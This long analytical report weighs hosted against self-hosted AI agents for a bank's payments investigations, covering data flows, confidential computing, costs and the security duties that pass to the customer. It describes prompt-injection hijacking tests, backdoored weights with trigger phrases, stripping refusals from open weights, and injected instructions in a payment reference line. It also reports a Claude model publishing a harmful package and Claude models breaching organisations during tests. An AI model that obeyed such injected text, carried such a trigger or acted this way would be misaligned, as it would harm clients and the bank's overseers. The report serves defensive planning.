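Running the backend in-house removes the stored copy but increases the traffic that crosses the bank's boundary. In the hosted service, the bank's program posts the rows to Anthropic once, and the harness then resends them to the model within Anthropic's systems. When the harness is at the bank, each of those repeated requests has to leave the building. Take a case with twenty tool calls in sequence, each returning 200 rows. In the hosted service, 20 × 200 = 4,000 rows cross the boundary. With the harness in-house, the first 200 rows cross twenty times, the next 200 cross nineteen times,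 and so on:

200 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 200 × 210 = 42,000 rows

Unless the harness trims the conversation, the same company could read the same 4,000 distinct rows either way, so the repetition exposes no additional data. Because each full request passes through the bank's gateway, the bank can keep an exact record of what the model received at each step. In the hosted service, the bank knows what it posted but depends on Anthropic's log for what the harness sent to the model.

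### "Inside your security perimeter"

In the headline for its November release, Anthropic promises agents "inside your security perimeter". In the announcement, the phrase refers to where the service runs. On this reading, the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history are inside the perimeter. The model isn't listed among them, and the customer decides where requests to Claude go. The table of what leaves the perimeter supports the claim for the software, stored history and keys.

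The documentation doesn't support the headline claim for the contents of the case. Vonk objects that the two conflict, because every model call sends tool results outside the perimeter. An allowlist doesn't change this, because it doesn't govern what the harness sends to the model. Vonk also argues that self-hosting moves responsibility to the customer but leaves the customer dependent on one model supplier.

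Anthropic used the word more loosely in May, when it introduced self-hosted sandboxes. It said that sensitive files and data stay within the "enterprise perimeter", and it included sandboxes rented from companies such as Cloudflare. The files stay where the customer puts them, but Anthropic's harness receives and stores whatever the agent reads from them. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* judged at the time that Anthropic was not handing over full control of the agent. That was fair, and the November release partly addresses it by letting customers run the harness as well.

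Whether the November phrase misleads a bank depends on what the bank counts as inside its perimeter. If it keeps client records in Amazon's cloud and counts its account there as inside, a self-hosted backend that calls Claude through Bedrock ordinarily keeps the data inside that perimeter. Cornelißen makes this point about companies that already use Claude through Bedrock or Google in a European region. If the bank's perimeter is its own data centre, the phrase is wrong from the first model call.

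Vonk advises public bodies to explain the difference in their data protection impact assessment, in which European organisations examine the risks of handling personal data. The advice also suits a bank's contracts. A usable statement would specify which company receives the model requests, what data they contain and how long that company may keep it, because "the agent runs inside our perimeter" could describe any of the self-hosted rows in the table.

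## Running the model in-house

Of the arrangements for the €480,000 query, only the one in which the bank also runs the model keeps the 200 rows inside the bank. The harness sends each prompt to the bank's own machines, so no model provider receives the case. The provider's retention periods and exceptions to zero data retention no longer matter.

A bank can keep its prompts from a model provider in three ways, but only the first two run the model on the bank's own premises.

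| | Open-weight model on the bank's servers | Proprietary model installed by a vendor | Rented model in confidential hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts are readable | At the bank | At the bank | At the bank and inside the protected hardware |
| Who can read the weights | Anyone | The vendor, and the bank too unless they are encrypted | The vendor |
| Can run without outside connections | Yes | Yes, in an air-gapped version | No |
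| Main thing the bank relies on | Its own staff | The vendor's installation and updates | The chip makers and the checked software |

### Downloaded and installed models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, took the first route when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers without sending any requests to Z.ai. They used a version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory it needs.

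At 8 bits, a model needs about one gigabyte of memory per billion parameters, plus room for the conversations in progress. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.2's successor has 320 billion parameters, so its weights alone would fill four 80-gigabyte graphics processors. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) priced suitable hardware at $30,000 for a model with 120 billion parameters and $240,000 for Kimi K2, which needs 1,000 gigabytes.

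The second route lets the bank run a proprietary model without a connection to its maker. In 2025, Google's Gemini became the first leading proprietary model that customers could run on their own premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer this for their latest models at the time. Google's system can be air-gapped, meaning it has no link to any outside network. In April 2026, Google Cloud added a preview of its latest Flash models, the lighter Gemini line, for customers whose installations stay connected. Cirrascale, an infrastructure company, sells Gemini on the same system, either air-gapped or connected.

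A vendor that installs its model on a customer's machines risks losing the weights, which are its main asset. Confidential computing is one way to reduce that risk, and it also makes the third route possible.

### How confidential computing works

Encryption normally protects data on a disk and on the network, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it. Anyone who controls the machine can then read the data in memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. *Confidential Computing Primer*, from the AI company Cohere, describes a commercial version in which Cohere rents out a model that its own staff should be unable to observe. The bank could use such a model for its payments agent while keeping the agent's harness in-house.

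1. The supplier packages the software that will load and run the model. Anyone who has the package can compute its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.

2. The machine starts the package inside the protected environment. The processor encrypts that environment's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so the host's operating system and administrators see only scrambled data.

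3. The hardware measures the firmware, the system and the model-serving software. It signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and it binds a fresh public key to the signed statement. This step is called attestation.

4. The bank's program has the signature checked and compares the measurement with the expected one. If they differ, it refuses to connect. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the environment can open it.

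5. The software decrypts the prompt inside the environment and passes it over an encrypted link to a graphics processor in confidential mode. The answer returns to the bank in encrypted form.

The same check can protect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted in storage and a key server releases the key only to an environment with the right measurement. A vendor could therefore install a model at a bank without letting the bank copy it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* adds that the check has to be mutual, with the vendor verifying the environment before releasing the weights and the customer verifying it before sending data.

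Hardware sold as "confidential" may protect the model's weights but not the customer's data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the service provider decrypts the customer's prompt and then forwards it to the protected environment. That design hides the weights but lets the provider read every transaction. A bank needs the version that keeps prompts encrypted from its own program to the protected environment. It also needs to run the harness itself, since a hosted harness would keep a readable session history.

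### Who must still be trusted

Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that Cohere's operators and support staff, the cloud provider, the network and other tenants cannot read a customer's data. This is a stronger promise than zero data retention because the customer can check it. It nearly guarantees protection against a dishonest administrator at the supplier, but it depends on several assumptions.

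The chip makers must keep their signing keys secret and measure the software correctly. Someone competent must also have examined the software, because a measurement proves which program is running but not whether that program copies prompts to a log. Even a source code audit is not enough if one party builds the final program alone, since that party could add something to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to solve this with a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and confirms that the results are identical.

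The weakest assumption is that no one with physical access to the machine will attack it. SC Media reported on TEE.Fail, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix. They used a device made of cheap electronics, placed on the memory connection, to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for attestation. With such a key, an operator could forge the signed statement and run the model on an unprotected machine while the customer's check still passed. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Cohere's *Security Model* likewise excludes attacks that need deep physical access, along with leaks through timing and similar side effects.

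Who is exposed to this attack depends on where the machine is. If the bank rents a machine in a data centre, the data centre's staff have physical access to it, which puts the bank's prompts at risk. If a vendor installs its model on a machine at the bank, the bank's staff have physical access, which puts the vendor's weights at risk.

Confidential computing can protect a model with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 processors, shrinking as the workload grew. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent with a careful configuration and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but a vendor is unlikely to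 have invented the poor result for standard software.

### How far open-weight models lag

A bank that runs an open-weight model gets a less capable model than the leading proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap in days by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks.

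| Model, 3 December 2026 | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the proprietary leader | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader, from China | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the US open-weight leader | 323 | 177 |

Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. A bank that downloads a model and uses it for two years will fall much further behind than the table shows.

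The gap also varies by task, which an average doesn't show. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and found almost no gap on exam questions but a wide one on longer work.

| Test, score in per cent | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
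| PortBench: rewriting whole programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so no developer can have trained a model on its answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on this test CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6. In July, UK AISI and CAISI saw a similar pattern in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest US models reached step 28.5.

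An investigation with twenty tool calls is more like these long tasks than like an exam. The bank should therefore test candidate models on complete past cases, because public scores on short questions would make an open-weight model look nearly as good as a closed one.

### Resistance to hijacking

A payments agent reads text written by strangers, so its resistance to prompt injection may matter more than its general ability. CAISI calls a successful injection "agent hijacking". It tests for this by having the model work as an office assistant and hiding an attacker's instructions among invented emails, calendar entries and documents.

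CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model and used the most effective one for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system write new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. The second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so the ranking could change in a broader test.

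The tailored attacks are a better guide to a bank's risk, because an attacker who knows or guesses which open-weight model the bank uses can download the same weights and practice attacks in private, without a provider noticing the failed attempts or suspending the account.

CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' additional safeguards on, but ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights. Some of the difference may therefore come from filters around the closed models, and a bank could add its own. The comparison is still fair to a buyer, because the bank would download the bare weights.

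Results for one open-weight model don't apply to another. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US ones. Its assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute covered hacking ability but not resistance to hijacking. A bank that prefers Kimi for its higher scores therefore can't rely on GLM-5.2's record.

### When owning costs less than renting

Owning a model costs roughly the same each month however much the bank uses it, while a provider charges by the token. The two cost the same at

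break-even tokens per month = F / (p − c)

where F is the fixed monthly cost of the bank's own system, p the provider's price per token and c the bank's own running cost per token.

Datasaur's *How many developers does it take to justify owning your AI?* (2026), a vendor's cost model, supplies usable figures. Forty software developers with coding agents use about 8.4 billion tokens a month. Over two years, this costs about $1.37 million with a leading proprietary model, or $6.80 per million tokens. GLM-5.2 on two servers with eight H200 processors each costs about $1.35 million over the same period, or $56,250 a month. If that sum includes all running costs, c is zero and

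$56,250 / $6.80 per million = about 8.3 billion tokens per month.

If each million tokens cost the bank another 50 cents to process, the break-even would rise to 8.9 billion.

The payments agent's investigation with twenty tool calls sent 42,000 rows to the model, counting repeats. At 50 tokens a row, that is 2.1 million tokens, so the bank would need nearly 4,000 such cases a month to reach 8.3 billion tokens. The true figure would be higher, because most of those rows are repeats and providers charge less for cached text.

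This calculation also compares a leading model with a weaker one. A bank that finds GLM good enough could rent it by the token. Hosted GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. The last row below assumes that 80 per cent of tokens are cached input, 15 per cent new input and 5 per cent output.

| What the bank would otherwise rent | Price per million tokens | Break-even per month |
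|---|---|---|
| A leading proprietary model | $6.80 | 8.3 billion |
| GLM-5.3, with every token billed as new input | $1.40 | 40 billion |
| GLM-5.3, with the mix assumed for an agent | $0.64 | 88 billion |

Two servers might not be able to process 88 billion tokens, and buying more would raise the break-even point again. Most of Datasaur's saving therefore comes from switching to a cheaper model. Owning the machines usually costs extra, and the bank gets confidentiality in return.

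Self-hosting costs more per token when the hardware sits idle. The monthly capacities in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis* work out to 176 hours of use, or 22 eight-hour days, which leaves the hardware idle about three quarters of the time. IntuitionLabs' *Hosted AI APIs vs Self-Hosted Models* (2026) estimates that self-hosting costs from $0.21 to $15.25 per million tokens, depending mainly on how busy the machines are, and concludes that no single break-even point applies to every case. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, found that the rent for a server with eight H100 processors also varies, from $12,600 to $40,200 a month. A bank can lower its cost per token by running overnight work, such as a review of old cases, on machines that investigators use by day.

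### The dispute over Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models come from China, and whether American companies should use them has become a political question. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). They compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairmen argue that a model may be harder to remove because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

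In a letter published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen accepted that companies may choose Chinese models for their ability, low cost and ease of customisation.

For a bank considering a Chinese model, the first question is whether its data would reach China. A model's weights are a file of numbers, and only the software around them can open a network connection. A Chinese model on a server that cannot contact outside addresses sends its developer nothing, whereas the developer's hosted service would receive every prompt. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a service provider's machines in the United States. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and under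 this arrangement the messages go to the American service provider, not to Alibaba.

Running a model in-house does not protect a bank from flawed or manipulated weights. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and then to ignore a suspicious transfer. The chairmen find that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They are describing a possibility, but a reasonable one, since a model can pass thousands of tests and still have a trigger that no tester has tried. The same concern applies to any model whose training the bank cannot inspect, including American ones, although the chairmen argue that Chinese developers answer to a government with hostile aims.

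A model with bad weights can also leak data if the agent has tools, for example by requesting an email containing client A's transactions. An egress allowlist and a restricted mail tool would block this request, just as they would after a prompt injection. These controls can't correct a biased judgment about whether a transfer looks suspicious. For that, the bank would have to rely on its investigators or have another developer's model assess a sample of the same cases.

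Some of the chairmen's evidence concerns neither risk. They cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from their own systems would not have made those institutions any less exposed. The chairmen also object to how the models were trained. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

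The more immediate problem for a bank may be supply. Z.ai is already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts trade with listed companies. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* described moves in July to add more Chinese developers, while Beijing was considering its own export limits. A bank would keep any weights it had already downloaded, but either government could cut it off from later versions. Amazon Ergo avoids these problems but lags by about three more months on Raschka's measure.

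### What the provider no longer does

The provider of a hosted model watches for misuse, which is why Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule. If a thief uses an investigator's login on the bank's own model, nobody outside the bank will notice. The model's refusals offer little protection, because anyone who controls the weights can remove them. The House chairmen estimated that removing them costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

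Providers also update their safeguards when new attacks appear, whereas downloaded weights stay the same. An injection that works against GLM-5.2 today will keep working until the bank adds a filter or changes the model. A hosted provider can withdraw a model with a serious fault for everyone at once, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the bank has to hear about the fault and act on it. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access control, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and policy enforcement among the jobs that pass to the customer.

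Some customers want this independence. While responding to a break-in, Hugging Face switched to a self-hosted GLM-5.2 and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, without letting the stolen credentials leave its systems. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* blames restrictive safeguards for hindering the defenders and warns that organisations increasingly depend on safety controls that someone else operates. Running its own model would free the bank's financial crime team from outside classifiers that can decline a request or pass it to a substitute model.

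Fixed weights also help a bank produce evidence. If a court asks in five years why the agent cleared a transfer, the bank can rerun the case on the same model with the same settings, though the answer may vary slightly. If the bank had used a hosted model, the provider may have retired it by then.

The other two routes fall in between. Confidential hardware that stops a supplier's staff from reading prompts also stops them from investigating misuse, unless the supplier builds an automatic filter into the measured software. With a vendor-installed model, the vendor may still be able to block its use. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider defines who may run its encrypted model, and a key-release authority gives keys only to systems that comply. If the vendor controls that authority, it could refuse the key the next time the bank restarts the model. A bank that wants independence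 therefore has to settle in the contract who holds the keys and when they can be withheld.

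## The security duties that pass to the customer

A customer that moves a component in-house also takes on the job of protecting it. Cloud companies call this arrangement shared responsibility, meaning that the supplier secures the parts it runs and the customer secures the rest. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, when a customer runs the sandbox for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic still protects the session and the work queue, keeps its customers apart and minimises what enters the agent's context. Anthropic leaves nine duties to the customer. If the customer runs the whole backend, it must also protect the queue and keep tenants apart.

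### What a bank takes on with its own sandbox

The bank builds the image used as the template for each sandbox, and Anthropic doesn't inspect it. Anthropic advises customers to apply the container hardening described earlier and to run the agent's code as an ordinary user. Without these limits, hijacked code could run as administrator and replace programs that later tool calls rely on.

An image can also be compromised before the first session starts. During an Anthropic evaluation, a Claude model put a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems downloaded it during routine work. One belonged to a security company, whose scanner ran the package and exposed the company's credentials, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. A bank takes the same risk if it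 lets its image fetch new packages without checking them.

Tools run with whatever permissions the bank gives the worker that collects jobs from Anthropic. If the bank connects its whole case archive to the sandbox, a hijacked agent on client A's case can read client B's contracts. Anthropic recommends connecting only the directories the tools need. The bank also writes the egress rules, and if it writes none, the agent can send those contracts to any address on the internet.

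The worker holds a service key that lets it claim sessions and post results. Anyone who steals the key could claim the bank's sessions, see the tool calls and post invented results, such as a payment history that makes a suspicious transfer look routine. Anthropic tells customers to keep the key in a secrets manager, not in the image, and to replace it immediately if they suspect a leak. A cancelled key stops working at the next request.

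Each service key covers one environment's queue. If clients A and B share an environment, code that steals the key during A's case can claim B's sessions too. Anthropic therefore suggests that customers who run untrusted code use a separate workspace and environment for each trust boundary. A bank should treat the payments agent's code as untrusted, because strangers write some of the text that the agent reads.

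To open memory stores, the worker needs a secret that arrives with each job, since the service key doesn't give access to them. The worker should pass that secret only to the sandbox serving that job's session. If the worker logs the secret, anyone who can read the log might use it to reach the session's memory.

Conversation content and tool outputs also pass through the worker and stay in the bank's environment, where Anthropic's retention limits don't apply. Deleting the session at Anthropic doesn't delete the worker's copy. Unless someone sets a deletion rule for that copy, client transactions accumulate in log files outside the database's access controls. If the rule deletes data too soon, the bank loses evidence that a supervisor may ask for.

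Memory has a similar problem. The worker keeps a working copy of each memory store in the sandbox and deletes it when the session ends, but if the worker crashes, the copy remains. If client B's session then starts on the same file system, it could read notes from client A's case. The Burn-After-Use experiment showed that crashes are a realistic cause of this problem.

Marking a memory store read-only keeps changes from reaching Anthropic's copy, but a command that the agent runs can still alter the copy in the sandbox, and later tool calls in that session may read the altered version. If the store holds the bank's rules for escalating a case, an injected instruction could raise the threshold from €10,000 to €1 million for the rest of the investigation, and Anthropic's copy would show no change afterwards. To prevent this, the bank has to turn off the agent's command line and avoid custom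 tools that write files, which gives up much of what a sandbox is for. It may be simpler to put such rules in the agent's standing instructions.

### What Anthropic can't check

Anthropic can notice unusual use of a service key but can't know that someone has stolen it. It also can't detect a compromised image, separate one tool from another inside the customer's sandbox, or make the customer delete data. A tampered image could therefore post false results for months while everything on Anthropic's side looked normal. The bank would need its own checks, such as comparing a sample of the agent's recorded query results with the database's log.

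Customers who rent the sandbox can leave its isolation to the provider, as Anthropic points out. Building strong isolation from scratch is slow even for specialists. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* reports that the company needed more than a year of engineering to give every agent session its own microVM. Cognition sells hosted agents, so it benefits if the work seems difficult. A bank could instead start from existing software such as Firecracker, but it would still have to configure, monitor and update that software.

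### Attacks on AI software that customers run

Attacks on Langflow, an open-source framework for building agents, show that the security of self-hosted software depends heavily on how quickly the customer installs updates. Banks, however, often assume that data is safer on their own servers because fewer outsiders can reach it.

Attackers were exploiting a critical Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure in March 2026, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. The security company Sysdig recorded attempts on its decoy servers on 18 March. A week later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of those known to be under attack. Federal civilian agencies had until 8 April to install the fix, as The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reports. An agency that waited until the deadline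 could have run a vulnerable server for three weeks after Sysdig saw the first attempts.

Sysdig's decoys record only attempted attacks, so its data can't show how many organisations had records stolen. But Sysdig concluded that attacks within hours are becoming normal for popular open-source tools, often before anyone has published sample attack code. A bank that installs updates once a month waits about 15 days on average to install a fix, 18 times as long as the Langflow attackers needed.

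Langflow isn't unusual. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* cites the security company CrowdStrike's figure that attackers go after 88 per cent of known flaws within two days. That figure presumably covers only the flaws that attackers use at all, since most published flaws are never attacked.

Until a flaw is fixed, a customer can only disconnect the affected software or limit what it can reach. In November 2026, researchers at Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that fixes existed for the five flaws the researchers had made public, but not for many of those they had reported privately. In controlled experiments, the researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services and found ways that flaws in AI tools could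 expose private networks.

The MCP findings apply to hosted agents as well as self-hosted ones. A bank that rents a hosted agent still needs a connector in front of its transaction database, and the connector usually runs at the bank. The bank therefore has this exposure whether or not it moves the rest of the backend in-house.

The time available for repairs is also shrinking. A disclosure deadline is how long the finder of a flaw waits before making it public. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic will adopt the 30-day deadline for serious bugs in 2027 because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Earlier publication should push software makers to issue fixes sooner, but each self-hosting customer has to install them itself, while a hosted provider can install each fix once for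 all its customers.

Sharing the agent program OpenClaw among many users in an organisation raises a different problem: "OpenClaw has no authentication", according to United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization*. The university built a sign-in system around OpenClaw, connected it to users' work accounts and ran each person's agent in a hardened container.

According to OpenClaw, its design is safer than most because it separates a trusted gateway from the place where commands run. Many agent programs keep the agent loop, the credentials and the command line in one process, so putting that process in a virtual machine leaves all three inside the same boundary. OpenClaw's separation helps if someone hijacks the agent's commands, but it doesn't control who can log in to the gateway. An organisation that opened OpenClaw to its staff would need both this separation and login controls.

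### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

Providers also have security failures. On 26 October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The start-up tested the systems under Anthropic's programme inviting outsiders to look for flaws, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

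The agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral said they needed less than 12 hours to find a way to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

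| | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Reached | A limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records |
| Not reached | Customers' conversations with Claude, source code and model weights |
| Response | Monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |

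Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone other than Cathedral had used the flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing everything it did, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

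According to Anthropic, a bank's stored sessions would not have leaked, although the names of its staff might have. But if Cathedral limited its own access, a criminal might have been able to reach the data it left alone. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are better evidence that customer data was well protected, though the test was short, with one team working for several days.

Alex Stamos, the security chief at Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Washington Post. He called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Both points apply to a bank that self-hosts, because it also buys software for payroll and sales. If an administrator uses one login for those systems and the agent's server, an intruder can reach client records by the same route.

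Yildirim mentions an ethical hack of OpenAI in September that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and bugs in shared services have shown customers each other's data. Anthropic's better outcome in October is therefore weak evidence about providers in general.

### Why counting incidents misleads

It is hard to judge from the Langflow attacks and the Anthropic intrusion whether customer-run or provider-run systems are safer. A flaw in customer-run software may cause many small breaches, while a single breach at a provider may expose thousands of customers at once.

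Suppose 10,000 organisations use one provider, which has a 10 per cent chance each year of a breach that exposes them all. Another 10,000 host their own agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a breach. Each self-hosting organisation is ten times less likely to have its data exposed in a given year, even though the self-hosting group will have about 100 breaches a year and the provider about one a decade. These numbers are invented, and if the provider's chance of a breach were 0.1 per cent, its customers would be ten times less likely to be exposed than the self-hosting organisations. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from a count of incidents unless they also know the number of users and the share of them that each breach exposed.

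Detection differs too. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before anyone reported it. By contrast, when Claude models broke into three real organisations during security tests in 2026, two of them never noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The Deep View reports that the models got in through weak passwords and exposed access points. If many organisations miss such intrusions, the public record understates the risk of self-hosting.

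Three organisations are far too few to estimate how many, though, and Anthropic's monitoring failed in the same episode. A provider can monitor its business systems closely and still miss what its models do elsewhere. The intrusions began in April, and Anthropic found them only in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

The two groups also disclose break-ins differently. A break-in at a leading AI company makes international news, and Cathedral had a commercial reason to publicise one. A bank that finds an intruder on its own agent server may tell only its supervisor and the affected clients. A bank making its own decision would learn more from how quickly it installed the last ten critical updates and how long its security team took to notice the last simulated attack.

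### Every's return to a hosted service

Running agents takes steady work even when no one is attacking them. Every, a publisher that also makes AI software, gave its employees personal agents built on OpenClaw. In May, Every (2026) described agents that wrongly reported having no connection to email or answered a request with only "Terminated". Some were useful, but getting them to work properly took "constant upkeep".

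The company Every ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), an AI-written summary of Every's account. Every's small team had to watch the agents constantly, repair crashes by hand and log the agents in again when their access tokens expired. Engineers call such a server a "pet", a named machine that someone tends by hand and must not lose. Anthropic used the same word for the single container in its first design. By October, Every had replaced its OpenClaw agents with one shared agent on Claude Managed Agents.

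Every's experience is mostly evidence about labour. It reported no break-in, and its agents ran on rented machines, not in a bank's data centre. Every also made two changes at once. They let it delete more than 86,000 lines of code, but some of that saving may have come from having one agent instead of dozens. ClawBeat's *Why We Replaced Personal Agents With One for the Whole Company* (2026), a summary of a later article, adds that few people kept using the personal agents and that employees often preferred to borrow a colleague's specialised one. Every had found in May that replacing OpenClaw's harness was not enough to make the agents stable.

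The upkeep still affects security. A team busy restarting agents has less time to install updates, and one tired of replacing expired tokens may be tempted to issue tokens that last for years. A bank has more engineers than Every, but it would also have more agents, stricter record-keeping requirements and possibly separate installations for clients with conflicting interests.

### When self-hosting lowers the risk

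Self-hosting can remove or add a copy of a bank's records, which partly determines whether it makes them safer. If the bank runs only the sandbox, Anthropic still stores every tool result, and the worker may keep another copy in its logs, which would give an attacker two places to look. If the bank runs the whole backend under a zero data retention agreement, the provider normally stores no copy. The risk then falls if the bank protects its own copy at least as well as the provider would have.

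Network access is the next condition. Anyone on the internet can attack a server that, like Sysdig's decoys, accepts connections from anywhere. A worker that only makes outbound connections gives outsiders no open port to attack, though an injected instruction can still reach it through the agent's work. A backend that investigators can reach only from the bank's internal network has a similar advantage, unless the bank's other software offers an easy way in.

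Staffing may determine whether a smaller organisation should run its own agent server. The customer needs people to watch the logs, replace stolen keys and install critical updates within hours, including at weekends. The reported eight-hour duty to act on Anthropic's safety notices would require much the same availability. A large bank with a round-the-clock security team can meet these conditions and spread the cost over many systems. For a small hospital with two IT staff who work only office hours, running its own agent server would probably raise the risk to patient records, even if the server never sent any to an outside company.

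## Harm an agent can do with access it was given

A bank with a round-the-clock security team may keep intruders off its agent's server, but the agent still has its own access to the records. One argument for treating it as safe anyway runs as follows:

1. The clients' data stays inside the boundary.
2. An agent can do harm only if data crosses the boundary.
3. Therefore the agent can do no harm.

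The second premise is false, and the first is false whenever the agent has a permitted way to send something out. The conclusion would follow if both were true.

### Harm that crosses no boundary

Security specialists try to protect three properties of information: confidentiality, integrity (the records are correct) and availability (people can use them when they need them). *Trust No AI* (2024) examines how prompt injection can compromise all three. The second premise covers only one way of losing confidentiality, and doesn't cover integrity or availability.

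An agent can cause harm even when the records stay on the organisation's own servers. A hospital's agent can leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary of a patient's record, and a doctor who relies on the summary may then prescribe penicillin. A benefits agency's agent can change an applicant's monthly income from €1,400 to €14,000, and the applicant loses a payment as a result. A company's purchasing agent can approve a false invoice.

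An agent can also breach confidentiality without any data leaving the network. For example, a manager might ask why a project is late, and an agent that can read every personnel file might answer that a colleague is being treated for depression.

### An instruction in a payment reference

Suppose a fraudster controls the new supplier that client A wants to pay €480,000. The fraudster sends one cent to A's account and writes an instruction to the agent in the payment's reference line. Each of the last four rows of the table shows a different thing the fraudster could tell the agent to do.

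| Event | Separate workspaces | Sandbox | Self-hosted backend | In-house model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
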